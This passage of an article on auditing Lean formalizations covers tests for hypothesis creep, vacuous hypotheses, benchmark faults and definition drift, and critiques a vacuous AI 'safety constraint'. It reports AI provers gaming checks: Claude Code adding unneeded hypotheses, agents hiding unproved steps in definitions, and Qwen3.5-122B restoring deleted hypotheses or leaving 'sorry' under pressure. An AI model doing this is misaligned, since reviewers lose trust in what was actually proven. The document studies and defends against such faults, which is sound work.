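Hypothesis creep would often fall into that undecided category. Suppose an agent has assumed a difficult lemma that follows from the other hypotheses. If the tool drops the lemma, the original proof fails because it cites the lemma. The automatic provers fail because the lemma is difficult, and there is no counterexample because the theorem is true without that assumption. The tests can therefore remove assumptions that are easy to prove unnecessary, but they probably wouldn't have reduced 42 hypotheses to 12.

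*KAPPA* (2026), a system for checking the proofs in statistics papers, runs a script to identify which of a theorem's hypotheses the finished proof uses. A hypothesis can remain in the theorem after someone rewrites the step that needed it. If a result from another paper appears only in unused hypotheses, KAPPA does not list it as a condition of the theorem.

### Contradictory hypotheses

ProofPatch's second test looks for vacuous theorems, such as one in the paper that assumes both n < 3 and 5 < n. If Lean can prove `False` from the hypotheses alone, they contradict each other. If Lean finds no proof, they may still contradict each other in a way that is harder to detect.

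To show that the hypotheses don't contradict each other, one has to give an example that satisfies all of them. Ilin's project did this at the suggestion of Sébastien Gouëzel, a maintainer of mathlib, and other reviewers. A separate Lean theorem proves that the Maxwellian distribution, with no electric or magnetic field, satisfies all twelve hypotheses. This check can't detect circularity, though. If Claude Code had added "the distribution is Maxwellian" as a thirteenth hypothesis, the same example would have satisfied it too.

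Che and colleagues took both ideas from older fields. Vacuity detection comes from *model checking*, in which a program examines all possible behaviours of a system such as a computer chip. A chip satisfies the rule "every request gets an answer" if no request ever occurs, so engineers began to check whether a rule held for such a trivial reason. Mutation testing comes from software. A tester changes a program slightly, say from < to ≤, and reruns its tests. If the tests all still pass, they are too weak to detect the change. In ProofPatch, the statement replaces the program and the proof replaces the tests. Isabelle and Rocq have long had tools that search for counterexamples before anyone attempts a proof.

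The third test, searching for a counterexample to the original statement, is useful mainly before a proof exists, because no counterexample should be possible once Lean has accepted a proof.

### How reliable the tests are

Che and colleagues ran the three tests on 1,527 Lean statements that had labels for whether they matched their informal originals.

| What counts as a fault | Statements flagged | Flagged wrongly | Share of unfaithful statements found |
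|---|---|---|---|
| A counterexample or contradictory hypotheses | 47 | 2 | 5% |
| Also a removable hypothesis | 85 | 10 | 8% |

The two mistakes in the first row are arguably errors in the labels. Both statements formalize an exercise from Ireland and Rosen's number theory textbook, which is to prove that n divides (n − 1)! unless n is prime or equal to 4. In Lean, n can be 0, in which case n − 1 is also 0, and 0 does not divide 0! = 1. Both statements are therefore false as written, though they are labeled faithful. Eight of the ten mistakes in the second row are redundant hypotheses in otherwise faithful statements.

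The tests miss more than 90% of the unfaithful statements because most of these are true and have consistent hypotheses, but are about the wrong thing. Only comparing them with the informal text can reveal this. A language model that made this comparison judged 84.5% of the statements correctly, and was no more accurate when given the test results. But on graduate-level statements, the model flagged 78 of 143 as unfaithful and only 40 of those were, while the tests flagged eight, of which seven were unfaithful.

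ProofPatch also guards against hypothesis creep more directly. A reviewer can lock a statement, and the tool then rejects any edit that changes it. To test the lock, Che and colleagues altered 50 theorems, for example by deleting a hypothesis, which made most of them false. They locked the altered statements and asked a language model, Qwen3.5-122B, to prove them. With the default prompt the model usually gave up, but in one run it put the deleted hypothesis back, and in four it left a `sorry` in the proof. A prompt that forbade giving up produced eight more files with one of these faults. The tool rejected all thirteen.

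Locking a statement preserves whatever the reviewer approved, so it helps only if the statement is right. In Ilin's project, locking the first complete statement would have stopped the number of hypotheses from rising, unless Claude Code had already put the extra ones in that statement.

### Faults in five benchmarks

Developers test AI provers on collections of Lean problems, which contain many statements that nobody has proved in Lean. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five of these collections. Its automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings in 10,318 problems, and the paper counts 398 of the findings as mechanically certified.

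These figures do not give an error rate. The audit counts copies separately, including seven versions of the miniF2F benchmark. Most findings are only warnings, such as 1,518 about divisions where the checker could not prove the divisor nonzero. Of the 398 certified findings, 199 are axiom declarations in a single benchmark, ProverBench. An axiom in a problem file gives the prover an unproved statement to cite, much like the hypothesis `h` above.

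The individual examples are more informative:

| Problem | What the Lean version leaves out | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A periodic word has smallest period N. Prove a property of the word. | Periods must be greater than 0 | Contradictory hypotheses |
| For every positive n, the sum of a_d over the divisors d of n is 2ⁿ. Prove that n divides aₙ. | n must be greater than 0 | Contradictory hypotheses |
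| Join 997 points in pairs. Prove that there are at least 1,991 different midpoints. | The points must be distinct | The statement is false |
| Show that any group of order 312 has a normal Sylow p-subgroup, where p is one of the prime factors of 312. | p must be prime and divide 312 | The statement is trivial |

In the periodic word problem, the Lean hypothesis was that no number below N is a period. Shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period of every word and no word can satisfy the hypothesis. A prover could therefore derive `False` from the hypothesis, and then the required conclusion from `False`. The maintainers have since corrected the problem.

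Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that the sequence problem allows n = 0. This makes the problem vacuous, because Lean's set of divisors of 0 is empty, so the sum is 0, but the hypothesis requires it to be 2⁰ = 1. In both problems, the missing condition belongs inside a hypothesis, so leaving it out makes that hypothesis stronger.

The statement about midpoints is false, because there is only one midpoint if all 997 points coincide. The group problem is true even in its faulty form, because p = 1 gives the subgroup that contains only the identity, so a search for counterexamples would find nothing. But p = 1 works for every group, so a proof that uses it doesn't need the order to be 312, and dropping that hypothesis would reveal the fault.

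The Lean version may also omit a condition that the theorem never needed. The audit lists an exercise from Axler's linear algebra textbook about a linear map T from V to W. The task is to find a subspace U of V that shares only 0 with the null space of T (the vectors that T sends to 0) and that T maps onto the whole range of T. The textbook assumes that V is finite-dimensional. The Lean version doesn't, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the assumption essential.

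The exercise is true in every dimension, so the Lean version is a valid generalization of the textbook's. Let U be a complement of the null space, so that every vector v is the sum of some u in U and some k in the null space. Then T(v) = T(u) + T(k) = T(u), so T maps U onto the whole range of T. The axiom of choice, which mathlib accepts, guarantees that every subspace has a complement.

Faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that had been impossible to prove. On these problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B went from solving none to solving three, and Kimina-Prover-8B went from none to two. In ProofNet, some statements were easier than the original textbook exercises, and correcting them lowered the scores.

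The audit also used language models to look for mismatches between the informal and formal statements. On a test set of 92 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87% of the known faults, but only 30% of its reports were correct. ProofPatch's tests, by contrast, are usually right but find few faults. It therefore seems sensible to use a model to choose which statements to examine, and a test or a person to confirm any faults.

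### Assumptions in definitions and fields

An assumption can also be part of a definition instead of a listed hypothesis, as in the debate theorem. Wei and colleagues call it *definition drift* when an agent hides an unproved step in a definition, so their auditor checks definitions as well as hypotheses.

An added hypothesis is usually hidden in a *structure*, which bundles data with conditions on the data as items called *fields*. For example, Mathlib defines a group as a structure whose fields include the multiplication and the associative law. Because the law is part of the definition, nobody has to prove it for groups in general, but anyone who wants to treat the integers as a group has to prove it for the integers.

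Ilin's project used fields in the same legitimate way. Claude Code first proved the theorem for any space that satisfies the 22 fields of a structure, then proved that the box without walls satisfies them all. It did the same for the 17 conditions in `VelocityDecayConditions`. Without the second step, the theorem would have assumed those facts.

A structure's field can also contain the theorem's conclusion. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) lists twenty benchmark entries that it labels as narrower than the textbook results. In eleven of them, the textbook's conclusion is a field of a structure, and the theorem only returns that field. Three others take the missing step as a hypothesis and prove the result from it. The library documents this and counts none of the twenty as a full result.

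Even a correct definition can mean something other than what its user intends. Ilin's theorem originally required the functions to satisfy `ContDiff ℝ ⊤`. Ilin and Claude Code thought this meant the functions had derivatives of every order. In mathlib it means the stronger condition that they are *analytic* (equal to a power series near each point). Gouëzel noticed the mistake as soon as Ilin announced the result, and said it was in the only line he had checked. The theorem now requires only two or three derivatives, so it covers more cases than it did under either reading of the old condition.

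To find such problems, a reviewer has to know which definitions matter. Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, describe a tool that lists them. Starting from a theorem, it follows references to other parts of the project according to three rules:

- It follows everything that the theorem's statement mentions.
- It ignores whatever only the theorem's proof mentions, because the kernel checks the proof.
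- It follows everything that a definition mentions, because a change there can change what the theorem says.

Axioms always stay on the list. For a theorem about Brownian motion, the tool reduced the list from 227 items to 14. For Carleson's theorem on Fourier series, it reduced the list from 1,963 items to 5, including the theorem itself. In a cryptography project that consists mostly of definitions, the average reduction was only 27%. Yanahama and Sannai did not measure whether the shorter lists save reviewers time. The tool treats mathlib as trusted, so it would not list `ContDiff`. A reviewer of Ilin's theorem would still have to notice the symbol ⊤ in the statement and know what it means.

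A review can become outdated when someone later changes a definition. Che and colleagues simulated approvals of 12,898 theorems across 229 pairs of successive mathlib revisions. ProofPatch flagged 118 of the approvals for another review, and in 78 of these the theorem's text had not changed.

### A safety constraint that rules out nothing

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalizes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in Lean. By this theorem, a person whose preferences between lotteries satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The paper then applies the code to AI alignment and describes a component called `safetyConstraint` as establishing "provable upper bounds on catastrophic outcomes".

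The code does not prove any such bound. `safetyConstraint` is a field of a structure called `AlignedAIPreferences`, so anyone who wants to apply the structure to a particular AI has to supply it. In words, the field requires the following:

If a lottery p gives a catastrophic outcome a positive probability, there is a lottery q that the AI likes at least as much as p.

This is always true, because q can be p itself, and Li proves elsewhere in the paper that every lottery is at least as good as itself. An AI that wanted a catastrophe more than anything else would therefore satisfy the constraint. The field also contains no number that could be an upper bound.

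Requiring the AI to strictly prefer q to p would give the constraint some content. For an AI that maximizes expected utility, the constraint would then mean that none of the AI's favourite outcomes is catastrophic. The AI could still risk a catastrophe whenever its favourite outcomes were unavailable.

Another field, `deferencePrinciple`, is supposed to make the AI respect human preferences, but the printed code reverses them. It requires the AI to like p at least as much as q whenever humans prefer q to everything they prefer p to. Suppose people consistently prefer a cure to a plague. Then they also prefer the cure to everything they prefer the plague to, so the AI has to like the plague at least as much as the cure. Li's explanation in the appendix has the correct order, so this is probably a mistake in the code. Checking for contradictions would not reveal it, because an AI indifferent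 between all lotteries satisfies every field.

The paper also claims to prove that reward models learned from suitable data have complete and transitive preferences. In the code this is an axiom, as the appendix acknowledges, and the axiom is false as printed. A reward model in the code consists of a utility function and a preference relation. The relation compares expected utilities by default, but Lean lets users replace a default. Suppose the dataset has one comparison, in which p beats a different lottery q, and the model's relation holds for this pair and no other. The model fits the data and meets all the axiom's conditions, so the axiom implies that any two lotteries are comparable. But under this relation p is not comparable with itself.

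Anyone who uses this axiom can therefore prove 2 + 2 = 5 without assuming it. Making the comparison of expected utilities part of the definition fixes the error, because users can then no longer replace it. Completeness and transitivity then follow from the order of the real numbers, and the conditions on the data become unnecessary. The error doesn't affect the proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem unless that proof depends on the axiom, which Lean can check by listing the axioms the proof uses.
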